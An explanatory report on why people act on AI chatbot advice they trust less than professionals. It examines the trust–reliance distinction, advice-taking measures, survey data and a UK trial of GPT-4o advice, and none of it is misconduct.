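# Over-reliance on AI advice that people do not fully trust

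## What does it mean to follow advice without fully trusting it?

People now take questions about health, money, work and relationships to AI chatbots, and some of them act on the answers while saying that they would trust a professional more. For example, someone notices a rash on their arm and can't see a doctor for two weeks. They describe the rash to a chatbot, which replies that it looks like contact dermatitis, a reaction to something that touched the skin, and that a mild steroid cream should settle it. They buy the cream the next morning, even though they would say they trust a doctor more.

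Many people are in a position to follow AI advice without fully trusting it. In a June 2026 survey of US adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 28% of all adults said they use them to get health information quickly (Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of expecting an adviser to be competent, honest and well-meaning, strongly enough to accept the risk of its errors. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an adviser's output, whatever one thinks of the adviser. The person with the rash starts relying on the chatbot when they buy the cream. If they had read the answer but waited for the appointment, they would have used the chatbot without relying on it.

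Both definitions have a long history. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor them, and named ability, integrity and benevolence as its grounds. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with machines, treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, make the same distinction for AI advice and add that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Some older authors defined trust as the act of putting oneself at risk. Under that definition the rash case can't happen, because anyone who buys the cream has trusted the chatbot.

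Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so a machine adviser can be "well disposed" in that sense. A user who suspects a company of wanting to keep them chatting therefore has a reason to distrust its chatbot, even if its dermatological advice is excellent.

Different kinds of reliance also call for different amounts of trust. Park and colleagues showed 121 people in the US and UK three chatbot advisers, then asked which one, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. Participants chose no adviser in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, but the difference makes sense because a person who only consults still makes the final decision, and so risks less by asking an adviser they doubt.

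### Why researchers expected the two to move together

Lee and See wrote about pilots, ship crews and plant operators, who can't fully understand a complicated machine or watch it all the time, so they have to rely on trust instead. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Behaviour also affects trust, because operators can come to trust a machine by seeing how it performs, and they have little chance to do that if they never use it.

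The accidents and failures of the time fitted the view that people's reliance on automation matches their trust in it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system too much and failed to step in after it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

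In Lee and See's model, trust is one of several influences on reliance, along with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine. Time pressure can also keep an operator from acting on an intention already formed. Most of their examples of a mismatch between trust and reliance involve an operator who trusts the automation but doesn't use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In the rash case, people rely on the automation without much trust because doing so takes so little effort.

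The alternative was also different. For a plant operator, it was often to take manual control, a few steps away. Differences in trust can affect behaviour when the alternative is about equally easy for everyone, but they may not when it means waiting two weeks to see a doctor.

Even in automation research, the link between trust and dependence is weaker than many people assumed. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Self-confidence may be part of the explanation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that self-confidence contributes more to reliance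 than confidence in the AI does. Someone who knows nothing about skin conditions may follow a source they rate as mediocre because they rate their own guess lower.

Trust and behavior may also be only loosely linked in everyday chatbot use. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent users, most of them students. About 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and 67% said they double-check before acting. The correlation between the two was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). This is thin evidence, because each attitude was measured with a single question and people who say they check may not do so. Still, if trust governed what people do with answers, we would expect less trusting users to check noticeably more.

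### When reliance is a mistake

The discussion so far applies whether or not the chatbot was right about the rash. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, or using an adviser for more than it can do. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice that would have helped, like the doctor in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) who turns down an accurate AI diagnosis. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

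The second half of the definition of over-reliance covers questions without a checkable answer. Whether to leave a partner, unlike whether a rash is dermatitis, is mostly not a matter of fact, but a person can still rely on a chatbot for more of that decision than it is fit to make.

Researchers agree on the main points of these definitions but differ on the details. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues insist that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, but also describe it as the consequence of excessive trust. That description is hard to reconcile with the case of someone who doubts the advice and buys the wrong cream anyway. They acknowledge that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce workload, so it seems better to leave the cause out of the definition and investigate it separately.

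People can doubt a chatbot's advice and still over-rely on it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 participants work with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Some of the participants who over-relied heavily would hesitate, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accept the false answer anyway.

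Definitions also differ on whether over-reliance depends on what the person would have done alone. Liu and colleagues count any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation as over-reliance, while an earlier definition that they quote counts it only if the person would have chosen better alone. Suppose the rash is really ringworm, a fungal infection, and the person would have guessed dermatitis without any help. They over-relied under the simpler definition but not under the stricter one, because the chatbot changed nothing. The simpler definition is easier to apply, but it includes errors that the person would have made anyway, which aren't harms caused by the advice.

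Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the adviser is on the question at hand. Lee and See describe several ways trust can be poorly calibrated. It can be too high or too low overall. It can also be too coarse, so that large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust, or too general, so that a person has one opinion of the whole system and none about its parts. Someone who says "I don't fully trust it" may be doubting everything the system says about equally, whatever the question. For example, a chatbot might be very good at explaining what dermatitis is and much worse at telling from a typed description whether a patient has it. A user who has the same mild doubt about both answers has poorly calibrated trust.

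A person can correctly judge that an AI's answer is unreliable and still act on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Four combinations, and the gap between two advisers

Treating trust and reliance as separate gives four possible positions towards any one adviser.

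| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The person believes the adviser and acts on the advice | The person believes the adviser but seldom acts on its advice, perhaps because they seldom get any |
| **Low trust** | The person doubts the adviser and acts on the advice anyway | The person doubts the adviser and ignores the advice |

If trust drove reliance, most people would rely heavily on advisers they trust and little on advisers they don't. The person with the rash relies heavily on the chatbot despite having little trust in it, and relies little on the doctor, whom they trust highly. This is a trust-reliance gap, where a person trusts adviser A less than adviser B but acts on A's advice more often.

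A person can have a gap between trust and behavior without distrusting the chatbot outright, because the gap is relative to other sources. Someone who rates their trust in a chatbot at six out of ten and in a doctor at nine has this gap if they act on the chatbot's advice more often than the doctor's.

"More often" also depends on both how often a person consults an adviser and how often they follow the advice they get. A patient might see a doctor twice a year and always follow the doctor's recommendation, but ask a chatbot forty health questions a year and follow half the answers. The patient would then follow the chatbot's advice twenty times and the doctor's twice, even though they are twice as likely to follow any given recommendation from the doctor, in line with their trust. The difference arises because the chatbot is more readily available.

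The table also doesn't show whether the advice is good. Acting on correct advice is appropriate reliance even when the person doubts the adviser, and ignoring it may be under-reliance.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists commonly use the judge-advisor experiment to study how people defer to advice they have received. A participant, the "judge", makes a first judgment, sees advice from another person or a machine, and then gives a final judgment. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), participants usually estimate numbers, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities, because this lets researchers measure advice-taking on a continuous scale.

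The measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

**weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)**

If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and then settles on 150, their score is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. Someone who stays at 100 scores 0, and someone who moves to 200 scores 1. A final estimate of 90 scores −0.1 because it moves away from the advice, and one of 230 scores 1.3 because it moves past it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the two are close, small changes can produce large scores. For example, with a first estimate of 198 and advice of 200, a final estimate of 204 scores 3.

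Researchers usually cut such values off at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the limit at 5 instead, which left room for people whose answers became more confident than the advice. Participants marked their answers on a slider between two options, such as whether or not a comment was sarcastic, and saw identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI.

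*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with about 17,300 participants. On average, people moved their answers 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and still 32% when it suggested low quality.

Averages like these can mislead. If five people ignore the advice and five adopt it fully, the mean is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Outside the laboratory, people often can't compromise, such as when they decide whether to buy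 a cream.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice was wise, so other measures are needed for that. If the true value in the example was 120, moving from 100 to 150 increased the error from 20 to 30. If it was 200, the same move halved the error, and the person should have moved further. The basic design also can't measure whom people would have asked, which is half of what produces a trust-reliance gap, because the experimenter supplies the advice.

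### What "convenience trap" adds

"Convenience trap" is a loose label with no established origin. It fits cases where people rely on advice more than they trust it because it is easy to get, and end up worse off, either immediately or over time. Unlike "over-reliance", the label implies both that easy access caused the gap between trust and reliance and that the person was left worse off, and each claim needs its own evidence.

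To identify the cause, suppose the doctor's office calls and offers an appointment in an hour. If the person takes it and doesn't buy the cream, the two-week wait explains the reliance. If the person buys the cream anyway, perhaps because the rash seems too trivial for a doctor, ease of access was not the cause. The same test applies to any other access barrier, meaning anything that makes a professional hard to consult, such as price, distance, embarrassment or fear of judgment.

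A person can follow advice they don't fully trust and lose nothing by it. If the rash is dermatitis and the cream works, they have saved themselves two weeks of itching. If it is ringworm, a steroid cream can calm the redness while the fungus spreads, and a person who then cancels the appointment ends up worse off than if they had waited. The fair comparison is with what they would have done without the chatbot, since they couldn't have seen a doctor at eleven that night.

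A survey that finds low trust alongside heavy use therefore doesn't show that people are trapped into relying on advice they don't fully trust. It may not even show a gap between trust and reliance if it measured how often people use chatbots rather than how often they act on the answers.

Someone who trusts a chatbot above any doctor and follows its bad advice over-relies on it, but is not in a convenience trap because they have no trust-reliance gap. A person can also be in the trap without over-relying. Every answer they get might be correct, and they might still lose something over the years, say because they stopped seeing a doctor who would have noticed the mole next to the rash.

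## How often do people use and follow AI advice, and how much do they trust it?

In US and UK surveys, people report trusting professionals more than chatbots. In US polls, more people also consult professionals than chatbots about health and money. Very few surveys cover whether people acted on a chatbot's advice. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). About three-quarters of participants said weeks later that they had followed a chatbot's personal advice.

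The share of US adults who have used a chatbot, and so could be following AI advice, has risen to 49% from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures cited by Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*.

### Financial advice

Gallup surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026, in partnership with Edward Jones, a financial services firm that sells advice through human advisers. Gallup drew the sample from a panel that it recruits at random, and the margin of error was 1.8 percentage points, according to Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026).

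In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports that Gallup asked people which sources they had turned to for financial guidance in the past year. About three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance. Of those, 73% had done their own internet research, 35% had asked family, 32% had gone to a professional adviser and 18% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. Gallup also asked all adults, including those who had sought no guidance, how much confidence they had in each source's expertise in managing money. While 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers, no more than 30% had at least some confidence in AI, and only 3% had a great deal.

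Kemp and Fortune both describe a mismatch between the sources people trust and the sources they use. The main gap is that most American adults have confidence in advisers, but only about a quarter used one in the past year (32% of the three-quarters who sought guidance). The mismatch isn't mainly between AI and advisers, because Americans both trust and use advisers more than AI.

Younger people, however, were more likely to use AI than an adviser. About a quarter of Gen Z guidance seekers used AI, and 14% used an adviser. The figures were about a quarter and 21% for millennials, and 7% and 55% for baby boomers. But the generations that used AI more also had more confidence in it. Confidence was 36% among millennials and 32% among Gen Z adults, compared with 15% among baby boomers.

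"Used AI for financial guidance" would also include both a person who asks what an index fund is and a person who sells their shares because a chatbot suggested it. The poll therefore measures how many people consult AI about money, but it is weak evidence of how many rely on it.

### Health information

Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 US adults from 20 to 26 October 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asking how often they got health information from each of seven sources. Healthcare providers were the most common source, with 85% of adults using them at least sometimes. Chatbots were the least common at 22%, compared with 36% for social media.

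The researchers then asked only people who got information from a given source at least rarely how accurate that information was. Among those people, 65% rated information from healthcare providers as extremely or very accurate, compared with 18% for chatbots, although nearly half of chatbot users called them very convenient, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported. If "somewhat accurate" ratings are included, the figures rise to 95% for providers and 76% for chatbots, according to CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*. The typical chatbot user seems to regard chatbots as a middling source.

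The 59% of adults who never get health information from chatbots gave no rating, and they may well trust chatbots least, so the 18% probably overstates how accurate the public thinks chatbots are. But asking only users helps show whether people use sources they doubt, because everyone who rated a source had also used it. About four in five of those who rated chatbots got health information from them without considering it highly accurate.

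This is evidence that people use chatbots despite reservations, but it is weakened by the fact that nearly half of these users said they used chatbots for health only rarely. If the rare users gave most of the low ratings, then frequent users may trust chatbots a good deal, and people who doubt chatbots may be using them little, as their doubts would suggest.

In its newer survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked about helpfulness instead of accuracy. Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. These figures can be compared only roughly with the 18% who saw high accuracy, because the two surveys defined users differently and took place eight months apart. Still, a difference makes sense, because a chatbot that lists three possible causes of a rash can help someone decide what to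 ask a doctor even if they don't believe any of the three.

Some of the reasons people gave in that survey for using chatbots come closer to reliance. A quarter of all adults said they use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Anyone in the second group who stays home because of a chatbot's answer is following its advice.

The June survey also found that using chatbots for health varies with attitudes to AI. Of adults who are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. The concerned adults who use them may still trust the medical answers, because their concern may be about something else, such as losing their job to AI.

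### A diagnosis of a serious illness

The widest difference in trust comes from a much smaller survey, reported in *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* (Aras, Drakos and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 92.3% of respondents said they would trust a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, and 14.6% said they would trust ChatGPT's. For a referral to a specialist, the figures were 96.4% and 17.1%.

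These percentages come from 568 people who were not randomly sampled, so they don't describe American adults in general. The researchers recruited participants between March and June 2024 through commercial survey panels and the networks of a health education organisation. Two-thirds were women, half were Hispanic or Latino, the median age was 31, and about a third worked in healthcare or science. The answers are also more than two years old, and many more people have used chatbots since then.

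The question matters as much as the sample. It is about a serious illness, which is among the hardest things for a chatbot to diagnose. Someone might never accept a cancer diagnosis from ChatGPT but still ask it about rashes and colds. If one survey question measures their trust in it on cancer and another measures their use of it for everything, they will seem to rely on a source they distrust, even though they trust it on the questions they ask it.

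Only 9.2% of respondents in this sample used AI for health or personal care, fewer than the 14.6% who would trust its diagnosis of a serious illness. In a model of which people used AI for health, trust in the healthcare system and in official health recommendations had no clear relationship with use (odds ratio 0.82, p = 0.20). However, the sample included only about 50 users, so the model could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The model also did not include trust in ChatGPT as a predictor.

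### Trust and use in the UK

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Each participant was given two of six topics and rated how much they trusted information on each from six sources: AI chatbots, experts in the field, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. The four-point scale ran from "not at all" to "very much".

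Trust in chatbots was fairly high. On health, 66.9% of people trusted them at least somewhat and 18.0% trusted them very much. On legal matters, the figures were 69.0% and 18.7%. The exception was personal relationships, where the figures were 37.6% and 9.7%. On every topic, people trusted experts more than chatbots, and they trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media.

Using chatbots at least once a week was the strongest predictor of trusting them. Across the six topics, the odds of trusting them were 3.27 to 4.54 times as high for these regular users as for less frequent users. On health, the ratio was 3.64. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, if 50% of less frequent users trusted chatbots on health, about 78% of regular users would.

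On the whole, the people who use chatbots are the people who trust them, which is evidence against the idea that the typical user is a sceptic who uses them out of necessity. The survey can't establish why use and trust go together, because respondents answered it only once. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, as Lee and See described for machine operators. People who enjoy new technology may also both use and trust chatbots more.

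In the Gallup poll, older Americans had less confidence in AI, but in the UK model each extra decade of age was associated with 14% higher odds of trusting chatbots on health. The UK model adjusts for how often people use chatbots, but Gallup's figures by generation don't. Older people may have less confidence in AI overall partly because fewer of them use it.

The sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and over-represents people who are comfortable online. Almost 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Trust among the UK public is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest, although the link between trust and use may apply to the public better than the totals do.

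### How far the wording moves the numbers

Polls about AI and health taken within about a year of each other produced figures ranging from a fifth to a half of American adults, depending on the question. The table adds two polls to Pew's. KFF, a health policy research organisation, ran one in late February 2026, which PBS reported. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center ran the other, a poll of 1,007 adults, which CIDRAP reported.

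| Poll | What people said they did | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| KFF, February 2026 | Sought health information from AI in the past year | About 30% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least rarely | 40% |
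| Ohio State | Use AI to make medical decisions | 51% |

The Ohio State figure is the highest even though it seems to describe the strongest form of reliance. Respondents seem to have interpreted "make medical decisions" loosely. Among those who used AI, 62% used it to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, and 44% used it to explain a test result or diagnosis. Only 25% used it to compare treatments or help make a treatment decision, which would be about 13% of everyone polled.

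Measures of trust depend just as much on what the survey asks. In a survey by TD, a bank, 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, about twice the share who had any confidence in its financial expertise in the Gallup poll. But American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that only 18% of the same TD respondents would trust AI to make financial recommendations on its own. A writer can therefore make the mismatch between use and trust look large by comparing a broad measure of use with a strict measure of trust, or make it disappear by doing the opposite.

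### Why two percentages can't show a gap

A trust-reliance gap exists within a person, but the Gallup figures describe a population. In a town of 100 adults that matched the poll exactly, 79 would have confidence in financial advisers and 30 would have confidence in AI. About 75 would have sought guidance, and 18% of those, or about 14 people, would have used AI. These totals would be the same whether all 14 had confidence in AI or none did.

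| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Have confidence in advisers | 79 | 79 |
| Have confidence in AI | 30 | 30 |
| Used AI for guidance | 14 | 14 |
| AI users with confidence in AI but not in advisers | 14 | 0 |
| AI users with confidence in advisers but not in AI | 0 | 14 |

Gallup's published totals would be the same whether every AI user went to the source they trusted more or every one went to the source they trusted less.

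More generally, if a share *u* of people use a source and a share *t* trust it, the share who use it without trusting it must lie between these limits:

**lowest = the larger of 0 and (u − t)**

**highest = the smaller of u and (1 − t)**

In the poll, 14% of people use the source (*u*) and 30% trust it (*t*), so the share who use it without trusting it could be anywhere from 0% to 14%. The poll doesn't narrow it down at all. The lower limit rises above zero only when more people use a source than trust it.

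That does happen with a stricter definition of trust. Only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so at least 11 of the 14 AI users in the imaginary town, or more than three-quarters, must have used it without that much confidence. The strongest conclusion the totals support about the title of Fortune's article is probably that most people who ask AI about money don't fully trust it. But they might not fully trust financial advisers either, and the totals don't show how many of them trust advisers more.

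Enock and Margetts found that people in the UK who trust chatbots more also tend to use them more, but this is compatible with a trust-reliance gap in nearly every user. Suppose Anna rates her trust in a chatbot at seven out of ten and in a doctor at nine, but follows the chatbot's advice every week and sees the doctor once a year. Ben rates the chatbot at three and the doctor at nine, and never uses the chatbot. Anna trusts the chatbot more than Ben does and uses it more, which fits the finding. She still has a trust-reliance gap, because she turns to the chatbot more often than to the doctor she trusts more.

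Existing data may allow some of the missing comparisons. In Pew's October survey, 96% of adults got health information from providers at least rarely, so nearly all the chatbot users must have been asked to rate providers too. A simple tabulation would show how many rated providers as more accurate than chatbots. Enock and Margetts asked each participant to rate both chatbots and experts on the same topic and have published their anonymised data, so anyone could count the regular chatbot users who trust experts more.

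Showing a gap between trust and behaviour also requires data on how often people act on advice from chatbots and from professionals. Pew asked only how often people get information, and Enock and Margetts asked only how often they use chatbots. Pyae's survey of frequent users measured trust and a behaviour in the same people, but the behaviour was double-checking answers, and the survey included no comparison with professionals.

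### What people did after a conversation with a chatbot

The AI Security Institute trial measured more directly whether people follow AI advice. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific, matched to census data. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions meant to bring out a problem, such as trouble sleeping, a stalled career or a difficult relationship with a parent.

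The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In eight of the groups, participants discussed their problem. Each of these groups had a different combination of three settings: whether the chatbot had detailed safety instructions, whether it was told to give specific and actionable advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant, including demographics and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

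All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed the advice.

In the eight personal-advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, because the chatbot gave advice there too, at about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The difference was 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the interval barely excludes no effect. Neither the safety instructions nor the instructions to be actionable made a reliable difference.

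People followed advice on health (73.0%) more often than advice on relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the overall and by-topic analyses can't have counted the same people in the same way, and the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages.

### Did people hold back when more was at stake?

People seemed to follow important advice about as readily as trivial advice, which was the finding that attracted the most concern. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out the most prominent piece of advice in each conversation and score how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. They combined these scores into a measure of stakes. More than 60% of participants reported following the advice even when the stakes were high or very high. The researchers also measured how severe each problem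 was, using both GPT-4o's scores and the participants' own ratings. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but 62% still followed it when they rated their problem as very severe.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't reduce their reliance when the possible consequences are worse, but the data are less decisive. The estimated effect of stakes was slightly negative, and its interval (−0.17 to 0.01 on the log-odds scale) only just included zero. The results are compatible with the share of people following advice falling by about three percentage points for each unit on the stakes score, which could add up to a noticeable drop between the least and most serious advice. There were also few cases at the top of the scale, because most people discussed fairly low-stakes issues.

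A yes-or-no answer is also hard to match to a 20-minute conversation, which can contain several suggestions. A chatbot might suggest that someone leave their job, update their CV and take walks at lunchtime. The conversation would score as high-stakes because of the first suggestion, but a participant who only took the walks could honestly say that they followed the advice.

Even so, the true figure for serious advice is probably not close to zero. People still took the chatbot's suggestions seriously after the session ended, despite a warning to be careful.

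### What the 75.6% leaves out

The figure is self-reported. Participants knew the researchers were interested in the advice, and some may have said they followed it to be agreeable or because they had intended to and misremembered doing so. The hobby group gives some idea of how readily people say yes, but it can't remove the bias completely, because people may be more embarrassed to admit doing nothing about a serious problem than about a hobby.

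The trial also doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour because of the advice. Someone who already planned to go to bed earlier might hear the same suggestion from GPT-4o, do it, and report following the advice. The hobby group can't correct for this, because those participants received different advice about different things. A better comparison would be with people who had the same problem but never heard the suggestion, to see how many went to bed earlier anyway. Participants followed advice more often when they had rated it as surprising, which counts against the idea that they only did what they had already planned. However, the researchers didn't vary surprise experimentally, so they can't say that it was the cause.

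Most of the advice was also harmless, at least by the researchers' standard. A second AI model checked every message from GPT-4o before the participant saw it and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures exclude any harmful messages that the filter missed. The standard was also hard to apply, as agreement between the professionals who rated example messages for the filter's training was only slight to fair.

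If nearly all the advice was sound, much of people's reliance on it was probably appropriate, and the trial doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad advice. It does show that a chatbot has a lot of influence over the people it advises. That influence would do harm if the advice were wrong and people followed it just as readily.

The trial also didn't compare the chatbot with a professional. Participants rated the advice on qualities such as its safety and its value to them, but the researchers didn't ask whether they would have trusted a doctor or career coach more, or followed that person's advice more often. The researchers also assigned the conversation instead of letting people choose where to take their problem. The 75.6% and the 14.6% who would trust ChatGPT's diagnosis don't together show that most people follow advice they distrust, because the first figure is from UK adults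 discussing everyday problems in 2025 and the second is from Americans asked about serious illness in 2024.

### Whether the advice made people feel better

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and at the follow-up, using questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Straight afterwards, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed.

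People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, and they rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better. Following advice was just as strongly associated with feeling better in the hobby group as it was among people who received advice on personal matters such as marriage. One explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

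Participants whose chatbot had personal information about them also felt slightly better at the follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group.

The advice doesn't seem to have badly harmed a subgroup of participants in a way that the averages would miss. On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, roughly 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse or moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were very similar in the advice and hobby groups, which suggests that these changes were normal variation over a few weeks.

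The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", but this is true only in comparison with chatting about hobbies. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial how either group would have fared with no conversation or with a human adviser. Improved well-being was also a lot to expect from a single 20-minute session. Participants' well-being scores were very stable over the study, with correlations of at least 0.89 between sessions, and career advice might take much longer than three weeks to help.

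The result is mildly reassuring about the idea of a convenience trap. A large group of people followed a chatbot's advice at a high rate, and a few weeks later they were no worse off than people who had talked about their hobbies. However, the study covered only one conversation, filtered for harmful messages, in a general sample of adults. People who use a chatbot every day or during a crisis might fare very differently.

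### Newer models and repeated use

GPT-4o is now an old model, so repeating the trial with a current one would be valuable. The closest later study is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people discussed relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information.

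The researchers set the topic for each day and did not return weeks later to ask what people had done, so the study isn't a replication. They measured over-reliance with a separate task about unusual uses for a household object. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible, and the task tested how many of these impossible suggestions people would accept, including when they believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. This is a cleaner test of accepting wrong answers than asking people whether they followed advice, but the task is very different from deciding whether to leave a partner.

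People's views of how competent and useful the chatbot was changed over the five days of the study, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute this more to repeated exposure than to personalisation. If using a chatbot changes how people see it, then part of the link between regular use and trust that Enock and Margetts found in the UK survey could come from use affecting trust, and not only from people using chatbots because they already trust them.

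Repeated use could also change how often people follow the advice. The personal information in the 2025 trial came from a single set of questionnaires, whereas a chatbot with memory can draw on hundreds of earlier conversations. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that the four-point effect they measured may be a lower bound.

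## Does distrust of AI make its advice less influential?

Distrust could weaken a chatbot's influence by stopping people from asking it at all, or by leading them to discount its answer. Experiments give fairly good evidence for the first effect and mixed evidence for the second. In several of them, people who said they preferred a human adviser moved as far towards an AI's advice as towards a human's.

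### Investing real money on an AI's advice

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran the most direct test in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. They first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. Participants then decided how much to put into some investments, knowing that they could win or lose real money. They then received a recommendation from a human or an AI, assigned at random, and could change the amount.

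*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three experiments in which participants took an AI's advice into account about as much as a human's. In one of them, the researchers also measured trust. Participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. This is stronger evidence than two separate polls could give, because the researchers measured trust, preference and influence in the same people.

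*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 138 participants each played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the second, 578 participants each played 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that people moved a little under halfway from their first investment to the recommended one. This falls between the 37% and 48% that the meta-analysis of 129 datasets found for advisers with neutral and favourable descriptions, respectively. Since participants did take advice, the equal influence of the human and the AI can't be explained by everyone ignoring both.

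However, the preference for humans was slight. The average was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference. Someone with a preference that weak has little reason to discount an AI's advice, so it isn't very surprising that the typical participant didn't discount it.

People who strongly preferred either a human or an AI did take more advice from the source they preferred. Musso and Kappes concluded that preferences "barely matter", which is fair for the average participant but less so for people who strongly prefer a human. The later finding that low trust did not reduce the AI's influence seems to conflict with this effect of strong preferences. But preference is different from trust, since a person can strongly prefer to deal with a human without thinking that the AI is incompetent.

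People's stated intention to take a source's advice predicted their behavior better than their preference between a human and an AI did, perhaps because someone can prefer a human and still be willing to act on an AI's advice.

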